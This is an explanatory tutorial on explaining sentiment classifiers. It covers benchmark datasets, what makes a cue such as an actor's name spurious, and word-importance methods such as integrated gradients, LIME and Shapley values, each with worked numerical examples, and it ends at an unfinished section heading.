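# Explaining Sentiment Classifiers and Detecting Spurious Cues

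## Sentiment classifiers and the kinds of explanation

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. Companies use it to sort customer feedback, and social scientists use it to follow public opinion. Some versions of the task add a neutral label or a five-step scale. Others also involve identifying the words that express the opinion, as Yimam, Belay and colleagues did in *SAINT* for texts in Amharic, English, German and Hausa. Much of the research on explanation uses the two-label version on English reviews.

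A classifier can give the right label for a bad reason. Take an invented film review:

> Nora Vance is superb as the judge, but I fell asleep before the verdict.

Most people would call this negative, because the praise for the actor is a concession and the sleep is the complaint. A classifier that outputs "negative" may have relied on the complaint, or on the courtroom setting if the courtroom dramas in its training data had poor reviews. A classifier that outputs "positive" may have given too much weight to "superb", or to the name of an actor whose films reviewers usually like. Explanation methods try to find out which of these happened, since the label alone doesn't show it.

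### The standard data

Researchers in this area often use four collections of reviews. One is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They took 11,855 sentences from film reviews on the Rotten Tomatoes website, split them into 215,154 phrases by grammatical structure, and had three people rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. Removing the neutral sentences gives the two-label set, SST-2, which has 6,920 training sentences, 872 development sentences and 1,821 test sentences. A widely used later version also includes the phrases as training examples, bringing the training set to about 67,000.

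The IMDB set holds 50,000 full reviews, half for training and half for testing. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) explain in the notes to the *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0* that scores of 4 or less out of 10 count as negative and scores of 7 or more as positive, so the set has no lukewarm reviews. *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) introduced two much larger sets. Yelp Polarity has 560,000 training reviews of local businesses, and Amazon Polarity has 3.6 million training reviews of products. In the Yelp set, one or two stars count as negative and three or more as positive. Yelp reviews average 153 words and Amazon reviews 91, according to *Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Categorization* (2016).

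The labels in SST-2 record how readers judged a phrase, while those in the other three sets record the score the writer gave. That score may not reflect the text, since a writer can give a restaurant four stars but write only about the parking.

### Labels from weighted word counts

The simplest classifier still in use counts words. It stores one number, a weight, for each word in its vocabulary. If word *j* occurs *c<sub>j</sub>* times in a text and has weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, the score and the probability of a positive label are

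$$s = b + \sum_j w_j c_j, \qquad p(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where *b* is a constant. The label is positive when *s* is above zero. Logistic regression, a common way to train such a model, looks for the weights that make the training labels most probable.

Suppose training produced weights of +1.9 for "superb", −1.5 for "asleep", −0.4 for "but", −0.3 for "fell", +0.6 for "Vance" and zero for everything else. The review scores +0.3, so the model classifies it as positive with a probability of 0.57. Replacing "Vance" with a surname whose weight is zero lowers the score to −0.3, which makes the label negative. These weights are made up, but a real model can learn a positive weight for an actor's name if reviews that mention the actor tend to be favourable. Anyone can check for this by looking up the name's weight.

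Word counts work well on long reviews. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, a logistic regression using counts of the 50,000 most frequent words mislabelled 7.76% of Yelp test reviews and 9.60% of Amazon ones. Adding counts of sequences of up to five words reduced the errors to 4.36% and 7.98%.

Single sentences are harder to classify because they offer fewer words to count. Socher and colleagues got between 79% and 83% on SST-2 from models that count words or word pairs. When they negated 21 positive sentences, the word-pair model switched to negative on only 19% of them. On 131 sentences of the form "X but Y" whose halves differ in sentiment, as in the Vance review, the same model labelled both halves and the clause after "but" correctly in just 27% of cases.

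### Labels from a fine-tuned encoder

In a neural network, the effect of a word can depend on the words around it. Nearly all current text models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Following the experiments on them requires only a few terms.

A tokenizer first splits the text into a sequence of tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may be two or three. The network then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, and tokens with similar uses tend to end up with similar lists.

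The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At the position of "asleep", for instance, a head computes a weight for every token it has access to and brings in a mixture of their information, perhaps mostly from "I" and "fell". A small feed-forward network then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there. The running total at a position is the residual stream, and apart from some rescaling it follows the rule

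$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

Because the stream is a sum, researchers can remove or replace a single head's contribution and observe the effect on the label.

The network turns its final vector into logits, one raw score *z* per label. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities, where the probability of label *k* is *p<sub>k</sub>* = *e<sup>z<sub>k</sub></sup>* / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup>*, with the sum taken over all labels.

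The gradient is the rate at which an output changes when a number earlier in the computation changes slightly. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to each weight and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Some explanation methods instead use the gradient of a logit with respect to the token embeddings to see which tokens the logit is most sensitive to.

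The best-known encoder is BERT. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained it to fill in missing tokens in books and Wikipedia articles. The smaller of their two main versions has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million weights. To turn it into a sentiment classifier, a developer adds a matrix with one row for each label. Multiplying this matrix by the final vector of a special marker placed before every text gives the logits. The developer then fine-tunes the network by training all the weights a little further on labelled reviews. Devlin and colleagues reached 93.5% on SST-2 with the smaller version and 94.9% with the larger one. BERT is more accurate than classifiers based on word counts, but it has no single weight for a word such as "Vance" that a person could look up.

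### Labels from a prompted language model

A chatbot-style language model needs no labelled reviews. A developer writes an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?", adds the review, and has the model predict the next token. Attention in these models runs only backwards, from a token to earlier ones, so the information needed for the answer has to reach the last position. There the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. To get a classifier, the developer keeps the logits of the two label words and ignores the rest:

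$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{pos}}}}{e^{z_{\text{pos}}}+e^{z_{\text{neg}}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{pos}}-z_{\text{neg}})}}$$

The "positive" logit minus the "negative" logit plays the same role here as the score *s* in the word-count model. If the logits are 10.4 for "positive" and 12.1 for "negative", the difference is −1.7 and the probability of a positive label is about 0.15. Experiments on the internals of language models often track this difference because it can change even when the label doesn't.

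Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven models on five datasets, including the five-label version of the Stanford treebank. In that dataset, the labels "very positive" and "very negative" begin with the same token, so the first token alone cannot separate them, and a sound method has to score the whole label. Replacing the labels with single-token identifiers such as letters avoids this problem, but it lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average.

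Cook and Song also compared ways of measuring a model's confidence. They scored each method by, in effect, the chance that it gives a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Methods that score the labels from token probabilities reached 0.74 to 0.77. Asking the model how confident it is, or sampling its answer ten times, gave 0.57 to 0.66.

Outsiders often cannot access a model's gradients or activations. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) notes that commercial services typically return only the answer, or a stand-in for its probability that is hard to compare across versions. Explanation methods that need gradients or activations therefore mostly work only on models with downloadable weights, unless the company applies the methods itself.

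Fine-tuned encoders remain competitive with prompted language models. In the same study, BERT-type models on four benchmarks, including IMDB and SST-2, matched or beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in many comparisons, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. Both of those language models are now old, but newer ones gave similar results in *NEPSEE* (2026), a benchmark of Nepali sentences. Fine-tuned encoders and language models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 performed equally well there when choosing between three labels, and the encoders did much better than word counts. Findings about how encoders go wrong therefore still matter, because people have good reason to use these models.

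### Why high test accuracy is not enough

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on texts that were not used in training. But these texts nearly always come from the same source as the training texts and contain the same patterns. For example, if reviewers liked most of Nora Vance's films, her name predicts a positive label in both sets.

Two classifiers can have nearly the same accuracy even if only one relies on a spurious cue. Suppose one responds only to the opinion in a review and the other also relies on actors' names. Their accuracies can differ by at most the share of test reviews they label differently. If they disagree only when a popular actor appears in a bad film, and such reviews make up 2% of the test set, their accuracies differ by at most two percentage points. On a test set of only those reviews, one could score 100% and the other 0%.

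*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes the same point about fake news and sarcasm detectors, where text length can predict the label. After a random 80/20 split, length predicts the label equally well in the training and test sets. The study recommends testing on a second dataset from a different source and checking accuracy again with length held constant.

Some dataset builders took precautions. For IMDB, Maas and colleagues allowed at most 30 reviews per film and used different films for training and testing, so that memorising a character's name would not help a classifier on the test set. The same actor or genre can still appear in both sets.

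Better test sentences help up to a point. Mueller (2026), in *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, a university lecture, describes a program that looks for a few words such as "great" and "hate" and otherwise answers "positive". It classifies "The movie was great" and "I hated it" correctly but gets "Atrocious pacing" wrong. A second program, which compares the numbers of positive and negative words, gets all three right but fails on "It wasn't great". A third gets that sentence right too, but the tester still does not know how it works.

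Accurate classifiers do not necessarily rely on the wrong things. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searched automatically for superficial patterns that sentiment classifiers exploit, using SST-2 and IMDB, and confirmed none. The search could find only patterns that a language model had proposed and written as a short piece of code. Even so, the result is a reason to test for reliance case by case rather than assume it.

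### Local and global explanations

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) defines explaining as extracting insights into a mechanism of a language system and communicating them in terms the audience understands. The mechanism can be the whole path from text to label or a single part of the network.

A local explanation covers one prediction, for example that the Vance review came out negative because of "fell asleep". A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many texts, for example that it tends to give courtroom dramas lower scores. In the word-count model the two are almost the same, because "Vance" adds +0.6 wherever it occurs. In a transformer the name may matter in one review and make no difference in the next, so a local explanation may not hold for other reviews. A global average can hide a fault that affects only a few texts.

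Explanations also differ in what they are made of.

| Material | What it could look like for the Vance review | Usual scope |
|---|---|---|
| Words | A score for each token, strongly negative for "asleep" and slightly positive for "Vance" | Local |
| Edited texts | The same review with another actor's name, and the label it now gets | Local, or global when averaged over many reviews |
| Concepts | How far "praises the acting" or "is about a courtroom" shifts the label | Local or global |
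| Internal components | An attention head that carries information from "asleep" to the position where the label forms | Mostly global |
| Training examples | The training reviews that did most to push the model towards its answer | Mostly local |
| Prose | A sentence from the model itself, saying that boredom outweighs the good performance | Local |

Researchers' preferences among these kinds of explanation depend on their field. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to sort about 2,000 papers and found that researchers outside natural language processing rarely look at internal components. After large language models arrived, nearly half of the papers from those fields used explanations in prose.

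### Three purposes

An explanation that suits one purpose can be useless for another. The first purpose is trust. Yimam and colleagues give the usual argument for explanations, that users who understand why a model chose a label can check the result and rely on it. But a good explanation should lead people to accept the model's correct labels and reject its mistakes, so one that makes every label look convincing fails.

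To debug a classifier, a developer needs an explanation that identifies a fault someone can repair, such as a weight on actors' names. The repair must also improve the classifier's labels on reviews where the name is misleading.

The third purpose is alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, including in situations that nobody tested. A sentiment model that has learned "reviewers like this actor" instead of "this reviewer liked the film" is a small, harmless example of a system following an unintended rule. Such models are useful for research because people can usually tell which label is right, and can plant a false rule in the training data to see whether an explanation method finds it. For alignment, a method should also find rules that nobody thought to look for.

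## What makes a cue spurious

An explanation may show that a classifier used an actor's name, such as "Vance", but someone still has to decide whether that was a mistake. Most people would say it was. The answer is less clear for a rating written into the review, or for the word "not". Researchers define "spurious" in different ways, so whether cues like these count as spurious depends on the definition.

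Bell and Wang surveyed how machine learning researchers use the term "spurious correlation" in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2024). Very few of the first 65 papers they analysed defined it by cause and effect, as statisticians do. Researchers more often objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or caused social harm.

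### Three definitions

Under the statistical definition, which depends only on the data, a feature is spurious if its presence changes the probability of a label. In a collection with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a word is spurious unless half of the reviews containing it are positive.

The robustness definition concerns the rule a model has learned. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) calls such a rule a shortcut if nobody would expect it to keep working after a slight change in the data. "If the review mentions Nora Vance, answer positive" is a shortcut because it fails when she appears in a bad film.

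Under the causal definition, a feature is spurious if it predicts the right label without affecting it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) give the example "The performances were excellent". Replacing "excellent" can change the right label, so that word is a genuine cue. "Performances" is neutral, but a classifier can learn to treat it as praise if it occurs mainly in positive reviews. The classifier may then label "lackluster performances" as positive.

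### The case against every single word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) defend the strictest form of the statistical definition in *Competency Problems*. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and would not label a review from that word alone. They therefore argue that no single word should make one label more likely than another in a task that requires language understanding. They call tasks with this property competency problems.

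Real collections of text depart from this ideal because people choose words habitually. Gardner and colleagues model this with a person who draws reviews from a balanced pool. Whenever a negative review contains "amazing", the person discards the review with probability *r* and draws again. Among the "amazing" reviews that remain, the share of positive ones is 1/(2 − *r*), which is one half when *r* = 0 and 60% when *r* = 1/3. Collecting more reviews in the same way does not bring the share back to one half.

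To detect such departures, they use a standard test. If a word occurs in *n* reviews and a share *p̂* of them are positive, against an expected share *p*<sub>0</sub>, then

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Suppose a word occurs in 400 reviews, of which 240 are positive. The observed share is 0.6 and the expected share is 0.5. The denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, so *z* = 0.1/0.025 = 4. For one word chosen in advance, chance would produce a value this high about three times in 100,000. But in a vocabulary of 28,000 words, about one would reach it by chance. Gardner and colleagues corrected for this, which raises the threshold to a *z* of about 5 for a vocabulary of that size.

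A high *z* is strong evidence of a correlation, but the correlation itself may be weak. The same 60% share gives a *z* of 1.3 in 40 reviews and 12.6 in 4,000. In a large enough collection, nearly every common word will fail the test.

### Should "excellent" predict a positive label?

The word "excellent" is good evidence of a positive review, and Gardner and colleagues accept that a developer who only wants accurate labels should use such words. But their claim is about testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* (Serrano, 2024) applies the claim only to two tasks where it is less controversial: detecting duplicate questions and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither).

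Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a small artificial grammar to show that words can predict a label for different reasons. Each sentence names a food, then has a verb such as "was" or "wasn't", then an adjective. Pizza and sushi are equally common, and a number α sets how much the reviewers favour pizza. The share of positive pizza reviews is (1 + α)/2, so if α is 0.2, 60% are positive, as in the worked example. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the right label, and the correlation would reverse among people who prefer sushi.

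"Delicious" also predicts a positive label in this grammar, but it does so because of its meaning. To remove that correlation, negative reviews would have to use words like "delicious" (after "wasn't") as often as positive reviews do. To make both the adjectives and the negations uninformative, exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones would need a negated verb. Even then, changing "delicious" to "disappointing" would still reverse the label. Whether a word predicts the label therefore doesn't show whether it affects the label. Eisenstein concludes that the statistical test cannot identify the harmful correlations without knowledge of the task, such as that changing the actors' names should not change a film review's sentiment.

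Balancing the data word by word doesn't solve the problem either. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four texts in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so every *z* is zero. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and it will then mislabel "not very good" because that text contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but a dataset balanced for every combination of words would leave a model nothing to learn.

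The causal definition needs some refinement too. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two quantities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that a text's label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question.

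The film title "Titanic" normally scores near zero on both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, since a reader needs it to understand the sentence but cannot label the review from it alone. Joshi and colleagues call any feature with low sufficiency spurious, but they say a model should rely on the necessary ones in combination with other words. This distinction is more useful than just calling a feature spurious, because it specifies how the model should treat it.

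### Sorting words by hand and by machine

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tried to separate genuine words from spurious ones automatically. They trained a word-count classifier on sentences from film reviews and took the words with the largest weights. "Spielberg" had a positive weight, and "seagal" (from the actor Steven Seagal) had a more negative weight than "failure". Two annotators then judged whether each word would, all else being equal, help determine the label. They agreed on 96% of the words.

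For each sentence containing a word, the method looks for a sentence with a similar context but a different word in its place. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence, and its match, with "rare" in place of "refreshing", comes from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. A sentence about the direction of "spielberg" and its match about the direction of "kevin" are both positive, so the name probably does not matter. Wang and Culotta fed the label differences, the closeness of the matches and some other measurements into a second classifier, which estimated how likely each word was to be spurious.

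The method's score is the chance that it ranks a random spurious word above a random genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.78 on film reviews and 0.66 on reviews from Amazon's Kindle store. Removing the words it flagged as spurious improved the sentiment classifier's performance by up to 20 points on film sentences where those words were misleading, and by up to 30 points on such Kindle sentences. It also lowered performance by about 20 points where the words had been helpful. Performance on all the sentences together gradually fell, so a developer who checked only that would conclude that removing the words had made the classifier worse.

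### Four hard cases

The definitions give these verdicts on four cues:

| Cue | Statistical | Robustness | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7/10" in the review | Spurious | Depends on how the new data define the labels | Genuine, if the label records how a reader understands the text |
| An actor's name | Spurious, if the actor's films are popular | Spurious | Spurious, with rare exceptions |
| "Not" | Spurious, if commoner in negative reviews | The rule "not means negative" is spurious | Genuine, but not sufficient |
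| "Problems" in product reviews | Spurious | Holds on similar reviews, may fail on other products | Genuine in many contexts |

Bastings and colleagues cite findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". The IMDB labels come from the writers' scores, so the rating nearly determines the label. It is also evidence of what the writer thought, and a reader would change their judgement if it said "3 / 10". But it is a poor basis for a rule because the rule would depend on how a particular dataset turns scores into labels. Yelp and IMDB, for instance, treat middling scores differently. A model that relies only on the rating also has no basis for classifying a review without one.

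The actor's name is the clearest case of a spurious cue, although even a name can matter in context. Joshi and colleagues mention the sentence "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the title conveys the praise. A classifier that treats "not" as negative everywhere, including in "not bad", has learned a faulty rule, but deleting the word from the data would make the classifier worse.

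### Why "problems" predicts praise

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, found that "problems" predicts a positive review for some products because people often use it in phrases such as "without any problems". "Fit" predicts a negative review because buyers expect a car part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't. A word-count classifier has no weight for the whole phrase, so the weight of a single word reflects the context in which it usually appears.

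Qu and colleagues trained one logistic regression for each of five Amazon product categories, using 200,000 reviews per category. They labeled one-star reviews negative and five-star reviews positive. All five classifiers did well on new reviews, and dropping any of the words used in the main experiment made them significantly worse. The correlations were therefore not accidents of the training sample, but they could still change between product categories. "Minutes" was positive for car products, which people install in minutes, and negative for pet products, which break within minutes.

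The researchers recruited 300 people online and showed each of them four words whose weights were hard to guess. The participants had to say which sentiment each word predicted, describe situations in which a reviewer would use it that way, and decide whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Six groups of 50 received different help:

- no help;
- a pie chart of the labels of reviews containing the word;
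- 25 positive and 25 negative example reviews;
- common phrases containing the word, with a few reviews for each;
- the chart and the examples;
- the chart and the phrases.

Without help, people chose the right sentiment half the time, which is no better than guessing. The chart alone made their answers more accurate but did not help them describe valid situations. They also did not find it more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than no help. The examples alone helped people describe situations but did not improve their choice of sentiment. Combining the chart with examples or phrases gave the best results overall. None of the tools made people more confident.

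These results reflect how readily people accept a correlation more than how well they judge it. An answer counted as right if it agreed with the classifier, and when people were asked whether the AI should use the word, the right answer was always yes. A tool that leads people to accept "problems" might also lead them to accept "Vance". Qu and colleagues warn that numbers without examples may persuade people that a model is right even when they don't understand why.

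### Correlation in the data and reliance by the model

A classifier relies on a cue if its output changes when the cue changes and the rest of the text stays the same. A correlation between the cue and the label doesn't establish this, because it is a property of the data that anyone can measure before a model exists.

A model may not rely on a word that correlates strongly with the label if another word carries the same information. Suppose "Vance" and "superb" always occur together in the training reviews. A word-count model could give "superb" a weight of +2 and "Vance" zero, or the reverse, or +1 to each. Each training review would get the same score under all three weightings. The scores would differ only for reviews that contain just one of the two words. A model that gives "Vance" zero weight will not react to the name, even though the name predicts the label perfectly in the training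 data.

Some cues are also harder to learn than others. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) added the word "honestly" to Yelp reviews, in proportions that rose evenly from none of the one-star reviews to all of the five-star ones. They fine-tuned BERT on these reviews, and it was 63% accurate on test reviews with the same pattern but 36% accurate when the pattern was reversed. When they drew instead from 15 phrases with a similar meaning, such as "frankly speaking", the gap shrank from 27 points to 19, although the phrases followed the labels just as closely. When they added "honestly" to comments labelled by emotion, the gap was 71 points.

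Models trained on the same data can also differ in how much they rely on a cue. Serrano selected words that strongly predict a label, then compared models' accuracy on texts containing those words when the label was the expected one and when it was not. On a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question, three fine-tuned RoBERTa models, close relatives of BERT, showed weak or no signs of relying on the words. Three older recurrent networks, trained from scratch, showed very strong signs. The RoBERTa models had already been trained on a great deal of other text, which may have given them better cues to rely on.

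Weakening a cue's correlation with the label does not guarantee that a model will stop relying on it. Serrano gave some training texts more weight so that single words predicted the labels less well, but most models still favoured the old associations. The reweighting had strengthened the correlations between word pairs and labels, which may explain why the old associations persisted.

When a model learns to rely on a cue, the way it represents the cue's meaning can change. Chew and colleagues filtered Amazon reviews so that every one containing "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. The words whose representations were closest to that of "movie" included "film" and "picture" before fine-tuning, and "flawed" and "disappointing" afterwards.

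A quick way to screen for reliance on a cue is to test the model on texts that contain the cue but whose correct label contradicts it, as Ravuru and Srivastava do. If the model relies on "Vance", it should label too many negative reviews containing "Vance" as positive. But errors on such texts can have other causes. Joshi and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model on two sets of counterexamples to the same cue in natural language inference, and it scored 56% on one and 94% on the other. The harder set contained grammar that was rare in the training data.

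Changing only the cue removes much of this uncertainty. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, where the edit should not change the label, from sensitivity tests, where a minimal edit should reverse it. Replacing "Vance" with another surname is an invariance test, so the classifier is faulty if its label changes. Removing "not" is often a sensitivity test, which the classifier fails if it keeps the same label.

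## Scoring the importance of words

The most common explanation of a classifier's output gives each token an importance score. Software usually displays these scores as a heatmap, with one colour for words that push the output towards "positive" and another for words that push it towards "negative". For the word-count model, every method below would give "Vance" its weight of +0.6, as long as the method explains the model's score rather than its probability and treats an absent word as a count of zero.

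The methods disagree once the effect of one word depends on another. The phrase "not good" is enough to show this. Suppose a model scores the empty text 0, "not" −0.2, "good" +1 and "not good" −0.8. If the two words acted separately, the phrase would score +0.8, so their combination lowers the score by 1.6. Some methods also need outputs for words that are only partly present. Let *a* stand for "not" and *b* for "good", each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and let the model compute

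$$F(a,b) = -0.2a + b - 1.6ab$$

### Removing a word

The simplest method, often called leave-one-out, removes a word and records the difference:

$$s_i = F(\text{text}) - F(\text{text without word } i)$$

Removing "not" raises the score from −0.8 to +1, so "not" gets an importance score of −1.8. Removing "good" raises it from −0.8 to −0.2, so "good" gets −0.6. "Good" therefore counts as evidence for a negative label, because "not good" is more negative than "not" alone. The two importance scores add up to −2.4 instead of −0.8, because each includes the full interaction of −1.6 between the words.

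Removing one token at a time from a text of *n* tokens takes *n* + 1 runs of the model, or 21 for a 20-token sentence. The method takes little compute, but it can miss a cue when other evidence is sufficient to produce the same output. For example, a model might output 1 if a review contains "Vance" or "superb" and 0 otherwise. In "Vance is superb", removing either word leaves the output at 1, so both get a score of zero. A developer would conclude that the name doesn't matter, although the model would call any review that mentions Vance positive.

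The developer also has to decide how to remove a word. Deleting it can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and replacing it with a mask token creates a text unlike the reviews used in fine-tuning. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, warn that the output may then change only because the network has never seen such an input.

### Gradients

A gradient covers all the tokens at once, for the cost of one run forwards through the network and one backwards. For each token it gives a list of several hundred numbers or more, one for each number in the token's embedding *x<sub>i</sub>*. Two common ways of reducing the list to a single score are

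$$\text{gradient: } \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{gradient times input: } \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

where *f* is the output to explain. The bars stand for the length of the list, measured either as the square root of the summed squares or as the sum of the absolute values. A length is never negative, so the gradient score shows how sensitive the output is to a token but not in which direction the token pushes it. Gradient times input keeps the sign.

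In the example, a single number represents each word. When both words are fully present, the gradient is −0.2 − 1.6*b* = −1.8 for "not" and 1 − 1.6*a* = −0.6 for "good". Both inputs are 1, so gradient times input gives the same values, which match the removal scores. They match because *F* changes linearly with each word's input when the other is held fixed. In real networks this change is not linear, so the two methods can differ.

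An input's gradient can differ greatly from its contribution to the output where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the whole output is due to that input. Similarly, when a classifier is already certain about a glowing review, the gradients may be close to zero even for the words that led to its prediction.

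### Integrated gradients

To solve this problem, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline *x′* that represents missing information, such as embeddings of all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

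In the example, both words are present to degree *t* at each point on the line. The gradient for "not" is −0.2 − 1.6*t*, which averages −1.0. The gradient for "good" is 1 − 1.6*t*, which averages +0.2. "Good" now has a positive score because "not" is too weakly present to reverse its effect over the first five-eighths of the line. The two scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the outputs for the phrase and the baseline, here −0.8.

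Software approximates the integral in steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 gradient calls sufficient. Most of these steps use embeddings that lie between the baseline and a real word and correspond to no text. A second model that computes −0.2*a* + *b* − 1.6*a*²*b* gives the same output as *F* for the empty text, for each word and for the phrase, so nobody could tell the two apart by submitting texts. But gradient times input for "not" is now −3.4, and integrated gradients gives the two words −1.27 and +0.47. Scores that use gradients therefore depend partly on how a model treats inputs that correspond to no text.

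Completeness can also fail in practice. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks switches abruptly along the line, and the gradient does not reflect these jumps. On general-knowledge questions, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the output change was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen held the choice of sub-networks fixed, the gap at 200 steps fell to 17%. Even without this fix, the scores ranked tokens better than chance for 91% of the answer tokens in a deletion test, so a ranking can be useful even when the scores don't add up to the output change.

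### LIME

Gradients require access to the network. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs only the outputs. It creates many versions of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each, and looks for a simple weighted sum that imitates the results. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when word *i* remains and 0 when it is missing, LIME chooses the constant *c* and the scores *w<sub>i</sub>* that minimise

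$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(F(z) - c - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

*D* is the distance between a version and the original text, so versions that keep more of the text get more weight. The width σ sets how quickly that weight falls as *D* grows. Limiting the explanation to *K* words keeps it short.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The highest-scoring words in one post included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

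The phrase "not good" has only four versions. If all four count equally, the best fit has a constant of +0.4 and scores of −1.0 for "not" and +0.2 for "good". It predicts 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.2 = −0.4 for the full phrase, but the model's output is −0.8. The fit is also off by 0.4 on each of the other three versions, because a weighted sum of single words has no term for two words occurring together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is highly non-linear even near the text. They suggest measuring how well the fit matches the model and showing users the result.

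The width σ can change the scores as much as the model does. If the empty text has zero weight, the fit passes exactly through the other three versions, and the scores become −1.8 and −0.6, the same as for removal. If the other three have equal weights, the score for "good" becomes negative when the empty text has less than three-sevenths of the weight of each.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the words are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The method adds the words one at a time in every possible order and averages the change that each word causes. Written over sets of words instead of orders, the score of word *i* is

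$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S\cup\{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

where *N* is the set of all *n* words and *S* runs over the sets that leave out word *i*.

The two words in "not good" can be added in either order. Adding "not" first moves the output from 0 to −0.2, a change of −0.2. Adding it second moves the output from +1 to −0.8, a change of −1.8. The average change is −1.0. "Good" adds 1 when it comes first and subtracts 0.6 when it comes second, which averages +0.2.

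Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions:

- The scores and a constant for the empty text add up to the model's output.
- A missing word gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, the word's score does not fall.

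The proof assumes that the model's output when words are missing is already defined. Lundberg and Lee use the average output over texts that contain the remaining words, which is hard to compute. The shapiq software tutorial *Explaining Sentiment Analysis* instead replaces each missing word of "I really loved this amazing film" with a mask token and shifts the outputs so that the fully masked text scores 0.

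Those six words have 64 possible subsets. A 20-word sentence has about a million, and each additional word doubles the number. Exact computation is NP-hard (*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, 2022), which means nobody knows an efficient method for models in general. Software therefore samples some of the orders or subsets.

Lundberg and Lee also showed that a fit like LIME's produces Shapley values if a version with *k* of the *n* words has the weight

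$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

This weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the fit must match both exactly. It correctly predicts −0.8 for "not good", but it predicts −1.0 for "not" alone and +0.2 for "good" alone, both off by 0.8. The explanation still leaves out the interaction between the two words, and the resulting errors are now on texts that the user never sees.

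### Why the sign of "good" changes

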